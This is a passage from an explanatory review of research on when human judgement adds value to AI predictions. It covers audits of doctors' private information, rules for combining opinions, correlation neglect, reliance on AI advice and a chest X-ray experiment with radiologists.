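Exact matching soon becomes impractical. The score's nine inputs have only a few possible values each, yet 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 different combinations, most with only a handful of patients. No two X-rays are identical. Matching similar cases instead is riskier, because the doctor may be responding to a small difference that is also in the algorithm's inputs.

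Alur, Raghavan and Shah, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), replace identical cases with cases that no algorithm in some chosen class can usefully separate. The class might be eight existing X-ray classifiers, or all decision trees up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, within it, every algorithm *f* in the class satisfies

|Cov(*f*, *y*)| ≤ α

for some small number α. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so this means that no algorithm's predictions have more than a weak linear relationship with the outcomes inside the group.

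The analyst first sorts all the cases into such groups. With a few algorithms, the analyst can simply put two cases in the same group if each algorithm gives the same answer for both. With an infinite class, such as all small decision trees, the analyst trains a predictor until no tree in the class can improve it much, then groups the cases by its predictions, in ranges of 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. Inside each group, the analyst fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the human's judgement alone.

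That formula beats every algorithm in the class, provided the human's judgement is informative enough. The proof is short. Inside a group, an algorithm's mean squared error is at least

Var(*y*) − 2Cov(*f*, *y*) ≥ Var(*y*) − 2α,

so none of them can do much better than predicting the group's average for everyone. The best straight-line formula based on the human's judgement *h* has an error of Var(*y*) − Cov(*h*, *y*)² / Var(*h*). Since *h* lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4. The formula therefore beats every algorithm by at least

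4Cov(*h*, *y*)² − 2α.

A doctor who does only slightly better than chance within a group won't improve the predictions much. For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor calls half of them ill and is right 60% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. The covariance is 0.05, so if α is practically zero, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.24.

Alur and colleagues tried this on 500 chest X-rays, with eight classifiers from a public competition and three radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the classifiers at spotting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight classifiers flagged the same 148 patients, 29.6% of the total, and within this group the radiologists' verdicts were still somewhat related to the diagnosis. One radiologist had a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 42.9% in this group, while the classifiers had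 100% and 0% because they flagged everyone in it.

These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so strictly speaking they had no private information. They noticed something in the images that eight classifiers had missed, but another classifier might detect it.

It is also doubtful whether a hospital should act on what the radiologists saw. The percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. The radiologist with the 84.0% sensitivity missed 17 of the 106 and wrongly flagged 24 of the 42, for a total of 41 errors. Flagging everyone would give 42 errors, all of them false alarms. If missing a collapsed lung is more than about 6% worse than a false alarm, the hospital should flag every patient in this group, even though the radiologist's verdicts contain some information.

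The method also works with larger classes of algorithm. In another experiment, people looked at photos of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had escaped. A predictor using 33 features of the photos was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. Yet the human guesses predicted success within every set of photos that small decision trees couldn't separate.

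Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the same emergency-room patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used 2,893 patients to form seven groups and tested the groups on the other 724. The doctors' decisions still carried information that small decision trees couldn't extract from the nine inputs. But adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a drop that could easily have been due to chance.

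The doctors' decisions may still be worth using for some patients. In each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the choice to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy left only one group to the doctor and automated 86% of the decisions. Among patients who didn't need a bed, it reduced the share admitted from 77.0% to 53.6%, but its sensitivity was 97.4%, below the 99% that clinical guidelines call for. Alur and colleagues evaluated these policies on the same 724 patients, so the ones that looked best would probably do slightly worse on new patients.

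### Why combining needs past cases

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no sensible rule for combining the two opinions, such as averaging the probabilities or trusting whoever is more confident, is safe in general. Applying such a rule would be easier than collecting all these records.

The following result assumes that each party gives calibrated probabilities, that a fixed rule turns these into a yes or a no, and that the goal is to be right as often as possible. A rule is reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worst* party, whatever the population of cases. Even by this very low standard, the only reliable rules are those that essentially always follow the same party. The one real exception is that the rule may switch to another party whose probability is exactly 0% or 100%, but not to one whose probability is 95%.

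The following 34 patients show how a sensible rule can fail:

| Patients | AI's probability | Doctor's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% | 40% | Healthy |
| 12 | 80% | 100% | Ill |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Ill |
| 3 | 40% | 80% | Healthy |
| 12 | 100% | 80% | Ill |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | Ill |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. For example, of the 15 patients the AI gives an 80% chance of being ill, 12 are ill. Each makes five errors alone. Averaging their probabilities gives 60% for all six healthy patients and more for everyone else, so diagnosing by the average means calling everyone ill, which makes six errors. Trusting whichever of them is more confident has the same result.

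Peng and colleagues prove the general result by constructing populations like this one. If a rule doesn't always follow the AI, it must go against the AI at some pair of probabilities. They construct a set of cases in which the rule is wrong when this pair comes up, and the remaining cases keep both parties' probabilities calibrated. On this set, the rule is less accurate than the AI and no more accurate than the doctor. They then do the same for the doctor and mix the two sets, which makes the rule less accurate than either party.

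Joint records of past cases would show that when either the doctor or the AI gives 80% and the other gives 40%, the patient is always healthy. A rule that used this fact would make no errors on these 34 patients. Calibration only measures how often the AI is right across all the cases where it gives 80%, not in the subset where the doctor gives 40%.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. It also depends on measuring success by the number of errors. With squared error, the average of two probabilities never scores worse than the less accurate of the two. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with other loss functions.

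Past cases can also show how often the human and the AI make the same mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) model each party as getting a noisy impression of the truth and being more confident when the impression is stronger. Their main claim is that complementarity, where a team beats its better member, is possible only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a certain threshold. This correlation is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them on the same cases. For two equally accurate parties whose accuracy is close to 50%, the threshold is roughly equal to that accuracy.

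This limit covers any rule that combines the two parties' answers and confidence levels, but not discussions in which they reach an answer neither had at the start. Guo and colleagues tested the limit on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier. The 2,153 pairings below the threshold gained an average of 4.2%, and the other 1,847 gained 0.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

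However, the claim that a gain is impossible seems too strong. The formula for the threshold is accurate only near 50%. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives 3.2, which no correlation can reach, while the paper's own example gives 0.8. Even that limit has a counterexample. If the noise in two such parties' impressions is normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.98, their errors have a correlation of about 0.86, which is over the supposed limit. But averaging their impressions still cancels a little of the noise and raises accuracy from 80.0% to 80.1%. So a high error correlation makes the gain tiny, which fits the data, but doesn't rule it out.

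Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a human who makes numerical estimates and wants a low squared error. If the human knows how their own signal and the AI's relate to the truth, the AI's signal helps whenever it adds anything new. If the human doesn't know how good the AI is, a gain is much harder to guarantee. The human can be sure of one if the AI is at least somewhat informative and the two don't tend to err in the same direction. If they do, a guaranteed gain requires the AI to be good enough, and the human bad enough, to make up for it. In two sets of forecasts, people and language models did tend to err in the same direction. An audit of past outcomes removes much of the human's uncertainty about the AI.

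### Whether the information would change the decision

An audit can find information that only the human has but that is useless for the decision, like the cough in the pneumonia clinic once a missed case carried a loss of 5. Shah and colleagues measure usefulness in each case by boundary regret, the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after hearing from the human.

In the earlier version of the clinic example, an unnecessary treatment has a loss of 1 and a missed pneumonia has a loss of 2. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia, so the AI's choice is to treat. If the patient has no cough, the chance falls to 25%. Treating then has an expected loss of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. The boundary regret is the difference, 0.25. If the patient does have a cough, treating is still the best choice and the boundary regret is zero.

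Half of the 32 flagged patients have no cough, so the total is 16 × 0.25 = 4. The cough never changes the decision for patients without a flag. The total equals what the cough added to the AI's advice in the original calculation.

This is true in general: the expected boundary regret equals the value of consulting the human. Let L(*a*, *p*) be the expected loss from action *a* when the probability of illness is *p*. Let *a*₀ be the best action given the AI's probability *p*, and let *p*ₕ be the probability after the human's judgement *h*. The value of consulting the human is the loss without the human minus the average loss with them:

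L(*a*₀, *p*) − E[minₐ L(*a*, *p*ₕ)].

Before you hear the judgement, the average of the possible updated probabilities is just *p*. (In the clinic, half of the flagged patients go to 75% and half to 25%, which averages 50%.) For any fixed action, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the probability, so L(*a*₀, *p*) = E[L(*a*₀, *p*ₕ)]. Substituting this gives

E[L(*a*₀, *p*ₕ) − minₐ L(*a*, *p*ₕ)],

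which is the expected boundary regret. It can't be negative, and it is zero if no possible judgement would make another action better than the AI's.

Human information can therefore improve predictions without improving decisions at all. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, the human's signal improved predictions more than in any of the others, but it had no value for the decision in any case because one safe action was always best.

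To see whether this happens with real doctors, Shah and colleagues went through 500 chest X-rays with the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition mentioned earlier. For each pair, they estimated how much the radiologist's reading improved the prediction on each image and how much boundary regret it had. They then calculated the correlation between the two under three cost schemes:

| Cost scheme | Action threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with any decision value | Top-disagreement cases with no decision value |
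|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors equally bad | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 | 11.2% |
| Miss five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 | 28.3% |
| False alarm five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 | 97.4% |

The last column covers the tenth of cases where the classifier and the radiologist disagreed most. A hospital might well send these cases to a committee. When false alarms are five times as bad as misses, this would be almost entirely a waste of time, because the classifier rarely gives a probability near 5/6, and disagreement at lower probabilities doesn't change what the hospital should do.

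The drop from 25 pairs to 7 is better evidence than the negative correlations, which aren't very informative. The −0.051 is practically zero, and the −0.112 comes from only the seven pairs with any decision value.

### Choosing which cases a human should review

If radiologists have time for only a tenth of the cases, the hospital has to choose which ones before anyone has read them. Shah and colleagues predicted what the radiologist was likely to conclude about each image and how that conclusion would change the probability, then ranked the images by expected boundary regret. They compared this ranking with three others, which ordered the images by how close the classifier's probability was to the action threshold, by how much the reading would improve the prediction, and randomly.

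The table shows the gain in points per 100 cases when the radiologist reviews 10 of them. With a threshold of 1/2, each additional correct decision counts for one point. With the other thresholds, a correct decision on the more important kind of case counts for five points.

| Action threshold | Expected boundary regret | Closeness to threshold | Expected predictive gain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
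| 1/2 | 8.83 | 7.43 | 4.55 | 3.92 |
| 1/6 | 9.99 | 9.65 | 6.10 | 5.34 |
| 5/6 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Ranking cases by predictive gain was not much better than picking them at random. Ranking them by closeness to the threshold did far better, and a hospital can do this without modelling its radiologists. Ranking by boundary regret clearly beat ranking by closeness only when the two errors were equally bad. At a threshold of 1/6, these two methods tied in 22 of the 25 pairs, and at 5/6 hardly any review was worth doing.

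The hospital does have to decide first how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Shah and colleagues ranked the cases for a threshold of 1/2, which treats the two errors as equally bad, and again for 1/6, which treats a miss as five times as bad. The two lists of cases to review had nothing in common until the budget went above 20%. When a miss was five times as bad, using the 1/2 list gave worse results than using the 1/6 list at every budget.

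### How an audit can mislead

The most basic mistake is to use judgements that the AI has already influenced. A doctor might hear the cough but always defer to the AI's flag. The records would then show the doctor agreeing with the AI every time, so the audit would find no private information and the hospital would conclude that full deference does no harm. Hospitals that have used an AI for years may have no independent judgements left to test, and would have to hide the AI's output in a sample of cases to get some.

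The outcome can also depend on the experts. If a radiologist's vote helps to decide the "correct" diagnosis, their reading will automatically predict it. Shah and colleagues avoided this by using the majority vote of the other four radiologists. Alur and colleagues also left out the votes of the three radiologists they tested. But radiologists with similar training may share the same mistakes, and then they get credit in the audit for predicting their colleagues' errors. Deaths and urgent operations are better outcomes, although decisions can affect these too. Sometimes the hospital also sees the outcome only for patients it treated in a certain way (the problem of selective labels).

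Poor calibration is harder to notice, and it probably affected the chest X-ray results above. When both errors are equally bad, a calibrated classifier's decisions are right at least half the time at every score. So if you choose 10 cases using only the classifier's score, even a perfect radiologist should correct no more than about 5 of them. In the experiment, choosing cases by closeness to the threshold gained 7.43, so the classifier must have been badly calibrated.

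Shah and colleagues had adjusted the classifier's probabilities by temperature scaling, which moves them all towards or away from 50% but never across it. This can't fix a classifier whose scores are generally too high or too low. The formula that added the radiologist's reading could, so some of the gain attributed to the radiologists may come from recalibrating the classifier, which doesn't require a radiologist. In their own simulations, multiplying or dividing the odds in the AI's probabilities by about 2.7 made the human's judgement appear to have value in around half of the cases where it had none. An auditor should therefore recalibrate the AI on past outcomes before measuring what the human adds.

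If you test each of the 669 combinations of inputs in the emergency-room data separately at the usual 5% level, you should expect about 33 to look significant even if the doctors know nothing extra. A small sample can also hide information the doctors do have. When Alur and colleagues ran their swap test with only 100 pairs of patients, the p-value was 0.061, just short of significance at the 5% level. With 500 pairs it was below 0.001. A hospital that audits a few hundred cases and finds nothing hasn't shown that its doctors' judgement is redundant, particularly if the doctors rarely disagree with each other or with the AI.

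## When people combine so badly that deferring is better

Even if an audit shows that doctors know things an AI doesn't, a hospital might get better results by deferring to the AI. This happens when doctors who see the AI's advice use it so badly that their errors outweigh what their own knowledge adds. To find out how common this is, researchers have to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

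### How teams compare with their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread within the groups. People with an AI did much better than people without one (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

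The average hides a large split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination was worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design, and an AI of the same accuracy, for different tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
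| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel task, someone who always copied the AI would have scored 73%. By Grove and Meehl's arithmetic, the team therefore made about 4 more wrong overrides than right ones per 100 reviews.

The kind of task mattered too. Tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, which accounted for about 85% of the results, showed an average loss (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance. The difference may arise because a writer can leave routine passages to the AI, while in most of the decision tasks the human and the AI each did the whole task and the human then picked an answer.

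In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review mostly covers one of the four arrangements a hospital can choose and offers very little evidence about combining the two opinions with a formula. The comparison is also slightly biased against the teams. Even if a human and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by chance in a given experiment, and the team is compared with that higher score.

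More recent experiments show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and analyse studies of generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the studies never tested the AI alone. Without the outliers it shrinks to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. Teams that divided the work between human and AI tended to do better, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work was the cause.

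The missing comparison is a problem in medicine too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies, most of which reported benefits for teams. Those benefits support giving doctors an AI, but a study must also measure the AI alone to show whether keeping the doctors helps. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* summarises a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that AI helped clinicians, juniors more than seniors, but that teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The clinical evidence on large language models is still thin. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies. Two of these measured diagnostic accuracy, and together they put doctors with AI at 1.59 times the accuracy of doctors alone, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide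 to show whether the AI helped or hurt.

Sometimes people have little to add. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave questions from nine datasets to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Excluding one dataset that was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A rule that sent questions to people when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

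Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is practically the same on a test set of 122 questions. People improved mainly by deferring, since about two thirds of the improvement came on questions that the model had got right, and the gain on the others was small enough to be due to chance.

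Still, people can improve on an AI that does better than they do alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who never responds to a lawsuit. The AI did better than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers with its help caught most of its mistakes and did better than the AI on most requirements.

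### Value minus misuse

Results like these are easier to interpret after separating what the AI's signal is worth from what people do with it. Amin and colleagues prove that

realised benefit of showing the AI's signal = marginal value of the signal − penalty for misuse.

The marginal value is what the signal would add to the human's own information if used perfectly. The theorem covers a family of losses that includes squared error, for which the proof is short. Let *Y* be the unknown quantity, *d*\* the best estimate of it from both signals, and *d* the estimate the person actually gives. The person's error is then

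*Y* − *d* = (*Y* − *d*\*) + (*d*\* − *d*).

The second part depends only on the two signals. Since *d*\* is the average of *Y* given those signals, the first part is uncorrelated with anything you could calculate from them. The cross term therefore disappears when you square and average:

E[(*Y* − *d*)²] = E[(*Y* − *d*\*)²] + E[(*d*\* − *d*)²].

The last term is the penalty, which is the average squared distance between what the person says and what they should have said. Subtracting both sides from the human's loss without the AI gives the theorem.

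"Human alone" here means a person who makes the best possible use of their own information. Real people don't, so part of the benefit from AI in an experiment may reflect how badly people used their own information without it.

If the penalty is bigger than the marginal value, showing people the AI's output does harm, as it did with the cautious doctor in the pneumonia clinic. Even when the penalty is smaller, the AI alone may do better than the person using it. A better AI doesn't necessarily help, because although its signal may be worth more, people may also misuse it more.

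### Counting the same evidence twice

One way to misuse a signal is correlation neglect, treating two signals as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same facts. For example, a doctor who notices a shadow on a scan might become much more confident that it is a tumour when the AI also flags a possible tumour, even though the AI may have responded to the same shadow.

Amin and colleagues model this with a large pool of cues. Each cue is equal to the unknown quantity plus some independent noise, with the same amount of noise in every cue. The human sees some of the cues and averages them, and the AI does the same with its own selection. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a signal made from twice as many cues has twice the precision. Write τₕ for the human's precision, τₐ for the AI's, and τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. In this model,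 overlap is

λ = number of cues that both have ÷ number of cues the AI has.

A perfect reasoner would separate out the part of the AI's estimate that is new to them. That part has a precision of

(1 − λ)² ÷ (1/τₐ − λ²/τₕ),

and the reasoner's expected squared error is one divided by the sum of this, τ₀ and τₕ. More overlap makes the AI less useful to the perfect reasoner.

A person with correlation neglect knows how precise each source is and weights each by its precision. Let T = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ, so the weights are τ₀/T, τₕ/T and τₐ/T. If the three sources had independent errors, these weights would be ideal and the loss would be 1/T. But shared cues give the human's error and the AI's a covariance of λ/τₕ. In the variance of the weighted sum, this adds 2 × (τₕ/T) × (τₐ/T) × (λ/τₕ), so the actual loss is

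1/T + 2λτₐ/T².

The person also becomes overconfident, because they believe their loss is only 1/T.

The table gives the expected losses when the prior and the human both have a precision of 1. The best of the three realistic options is in bold.

| Overlap | AI precision | Human alone | AI alone | Human with correlation neglect | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.433** | 0.420 |
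| 0.45 | 2.0 | 0.500 | **0.333** | 0.363 | 0.331 |
| 0.67 | 0.4 | **0.500** | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | **0.488** | 0.462 |
| 0.67 | 1.3 | 0.500 | **0.435** | 0.463 | 0.427 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | **0.500** | 0.526 | 0.527 | 0.486 |

Showing this person the AI's estimate beats leaving them alone if

τₐ > (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1).

When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so even a very weak AI helps. When it is above one half, most of what the AI contributes is old news, and a weak AI does harm. The AI alone beats the person who uses it if

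2λτₐ(τ₀ + τₐ) > τₕT.

At an overlap of 0.45, the assisted human is the best choice until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55, after which the AI should decide alone. At an overlap of 0.67, the AI's help is harmful when its precision is below 0.68 and useful from 0.68 to about 1.10, after which the AI should decide alone. Above an overlap of 0.75, the assisted human is never the best choice, and whichever of the human and the AI is more precise should decide alone.

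When the overlap is 0.45 and the AI's precision is 2, a person with correlation neglect has a loss of 0.363, while deferring gives a loss of 0.333. Combining perfectly would only reduce that to 0.331, so deferring gives up very little. The overlapping 45% of the AI's evidence amounts to a precision of 0.9, and the human's total precision is 1, so the AI already has nine tenths of what the human knows. The ideal weight on the human's own estimate is about 6%, but the person with correlation neglect gives it 25%.

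Deferring gives up more near the point where the AI alone starts to outperform the biased human. At a precision of 1.55, both have a loss of about 0.393, while the ideal is 0.373. A hospital that switched to full deference at that point would give up a possible improvement of 5%. Teaching people to allow for the overlap would also be most worthwhile here, though if the AI were upgraded a year later, the training might then gain them almost nothing.

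These ideal figures assume that the AI reports a single number. If it listed its cues instead, the human could see which ones were new, and the ideal loss at a precision of 2 would fall from 0.331 to 0.323.

### Does the AI alone eventually win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that "automation is inevitable" as AI improves. In their model, whenever the overlap is above zero, a sufficiently precise AI alone outperforms a person with correlation neglect. But this depends on two assumptions that could easily fail.

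The first is that people never learn. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would never do worse than the AI alone, however precise it became. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue for training people and for interfaces that separate the AI's new information from what the user already knows. It is less clear whether doctors would learn from experience alone. They would need to find out how cases ended, and to notice that agreement with the AI should have reassured them less than it did.

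The other assumption is that the overlap stays fixed as the AI's precision grows, which requires the AI to collect more and more of the human's own cues. At an overlap of 0.45, the AI has all of them by the time its precision reaches 2.22. The human then has no private information left, so the human's signal is redundant and automation becomes optimal in the model.

In practice, some of that information may stay out of the AI's reach, such as the way a patient winces or something a relative mentions in the corridor. Amin and colleagues allow for this when they explain where overlap comes from, by dividing the cues into those the AI can access and those it can't. The AI's precision can't exceed the total precision of the cues it can access. Suppose that total is 1.4 and the overlap is 0.45. Deferring would be better only if the AI's precision reached 1.55, so even a person who double-counts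 evidence remains worth consulting as long as the AI can access only those cues.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no questions and finds that the takeover point is always within the feasible range, where the AI shares no more cues with the human than the human has. The AI in the paper can draw on every cue, so this result doesn't answer the objection.

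The accessible pool can also grow, and the effect depends on what is added. Giving a classifier the patients' notes would bring it closer to the point where deferring to it entirely is better. But if a hospital adds a genetic test that doctors never look at, the overlap falls. With an overlap of 0.2, for example, the AI would need a precision of about 3.1 before it did better alone.

Overlap also seems to vary from one model to another. Amin and colleagues expect it to be stable within a field because they assume that better models pick up more cues at random from the same pool. But when Kong and colleagues estimated it for people answering exam questions with one of two language models, they got 0.127 for the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and 0.071 for the stronger one, GPT-4o, which provided more information that people didn't already have.

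So automation isn't inevitable, but under the model it is likely to be right once the AI has most of the human's evidence and much more. Even a little misuse of the AI's advice then does more harm than the human's remaining knowledge can offset.

### Relying too much and relying too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance explains why people with an AI can do worse than they would have done without it. Full deference can't fix over-reliance because it accepts all of the AI's incorrect advice, yet people often discuss over-reliance as though it were a reason to take the decision away from the human. As with the hotel reviews, a team answering yes-or-no questions does worse than the AI alone only if it rejects correct advice more often than incorrect advice, so under-reliance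 explains why people with an AI can do worse than the AI.

Correlation neglect can look like too much trust in a weak AI or too little trust in a strong one. At an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.4, a person with this bias gives the AI's estimate a weight of 17%, when the ideal is 8%. If the AI's precision rises to 1.3, they give it 39%, when the ideal is 44%. Telling staff to trust the AI less would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

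Under-reliance may be a more common problem than over-reliance. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI answering questions together. People missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where it could have. In the study of default judgments, over-reliance occurred across the requirements but affected few cases, and the gains from accepting correct advice were larger than the losses from over-reliance.

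Kong and colleagues measured both problems using ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence level, then saw a response from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference too small to show that either did better.

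The shortfall with GPT-4o had more to do with workers underweighting the AI than with double counting. They gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the overlap was too low for double counting to explain much. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect. The estimate of a quarter may be too harsh on the workers, because Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right over up to 50 attempts, and the workers saw only one response. A separate experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people under-respond to AI more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI's.

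Under-reliance can make deferring the better choice even when the person's evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's, but deferring then gives up much more accuracy than it would with overlap. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, and an AI with separate evidence is twice as precise, which in Kong and colleagues' model makes it right 64% of the time. If the person gives the AI a quarter of the proper weight, they will also be right 64% of the time, and with any better AI, the same underweighting would make them less accurate than the AI alone. An ideal combination would be right 67% of the time. A hospital that compared only the AI with its assisted doctors would see no reason to keep the doctors, and would miss the chance to gain those 3 points by combining the two better.

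Low trust does limit the harm from double counting. In the same model, a weak AI harms a person who trusts it fully and neglects correlation whenever the overlap is above 0.5. If the person gives the AI only as much weight as ChatBench's workers did, it harms them only when the overlap is above about 0.86. So persuading people to trust an AI fully, without teaching them to allow for shared evidence, can make their decisions worse.

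To test how much better-judged trust would help, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that, when a worker and the AI disagreed, chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and accuracy rose from 85.1% to 87.7%. Always deferring to the AI would still have been slightly better, at 88.4%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, probably because the workers could read the model's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong.

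## Evidence from radiology

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists had a little useful information that a chest X-ray classifier lacked. Seeing the classifier's predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, even though the classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

All 324 patients had been given chest X-rays at Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists read each X-ray either on its own, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

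Radiologists vary so much in skill that comparing a group who had the AI with a group who didn't would have required a huge number of them. Agarwal and colleagues mostly compared radiologists with themselves instead, using three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | Fifteen patients in each format, none of them twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four formats, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
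| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Only the second and third designs show how the AI changes a radiologist's opinion of a particular patient. The two-week gaps in the second design were meant to let the radiologists forget what they had seen. They seem to have worked, because seeing the AI's prediction in one session didn't shift a radiologist's answers towards it in the next.

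Before starting, every participant studied fifty example X-rays with the AI's output and passed a quiz checking that they knew the AI used only the image. Participants agreed with the specialists about as often as the radiologists who originally diagnosed these patients did. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The five specialists who set the diagnostic standard read all 324 X-rays along with the patients' histories. A patient counted as having a condition if the average of the five specialists' probabilities was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the middle of the chest). A radiologist's error is the distance between their probability and the standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if not. When radiologists had only the X-ray,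 their average error was 0.226.

The clinical history reduced the error by 0.009, or 4.0%. The AI's predictions had no detectable effect. The estimated change was an increase of 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004, which makes a reduction of much more than 2% unlikely.

The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its predictions. Seeing a prediction made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent but less accurate when its prediction was somewhere in the middle, and the two effects cancelled out. The AI also tended to improve the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure and to reduce the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

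### What the clinical history was worth

The benefit of the history depends on what counts as the right answer. The specialists saw the histories too, so a radiologist with the history is more likely to agree with them, whether or not it brings anyone closer to the truth. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards:

| Standard | Change in error from the history | Standard error |
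|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | −0.009 | 0.004 |
| Other participants, with the history | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | +0.003 | 0.004 |
| Five specialists, clear-cut cases only | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Five specialists, after recalibrating the radiologists' probabilities | −0.002 | 0.003 |

The gain disappears when the radiologists are judged against people who saw only the X-ray. The history could still be useful, because if it really changes the diagnosis, people who haven't read it are a poor standard. But without definitive tests, we can't tell from the experiment whether the history made the radiologists more accurate or only made them agree more with others who had read it.

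The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When the standard is the average of the other participants' assessments, the AI beats only 43% of radiologists if those participants had the patient's history and 48% if they didn't. So the claim that most radiologists would do better by copying the AI relies on the five specialists being a better guide to the truth than a larger group of ordinary radiologists. They probably are, given their experience, but nobody can check this.

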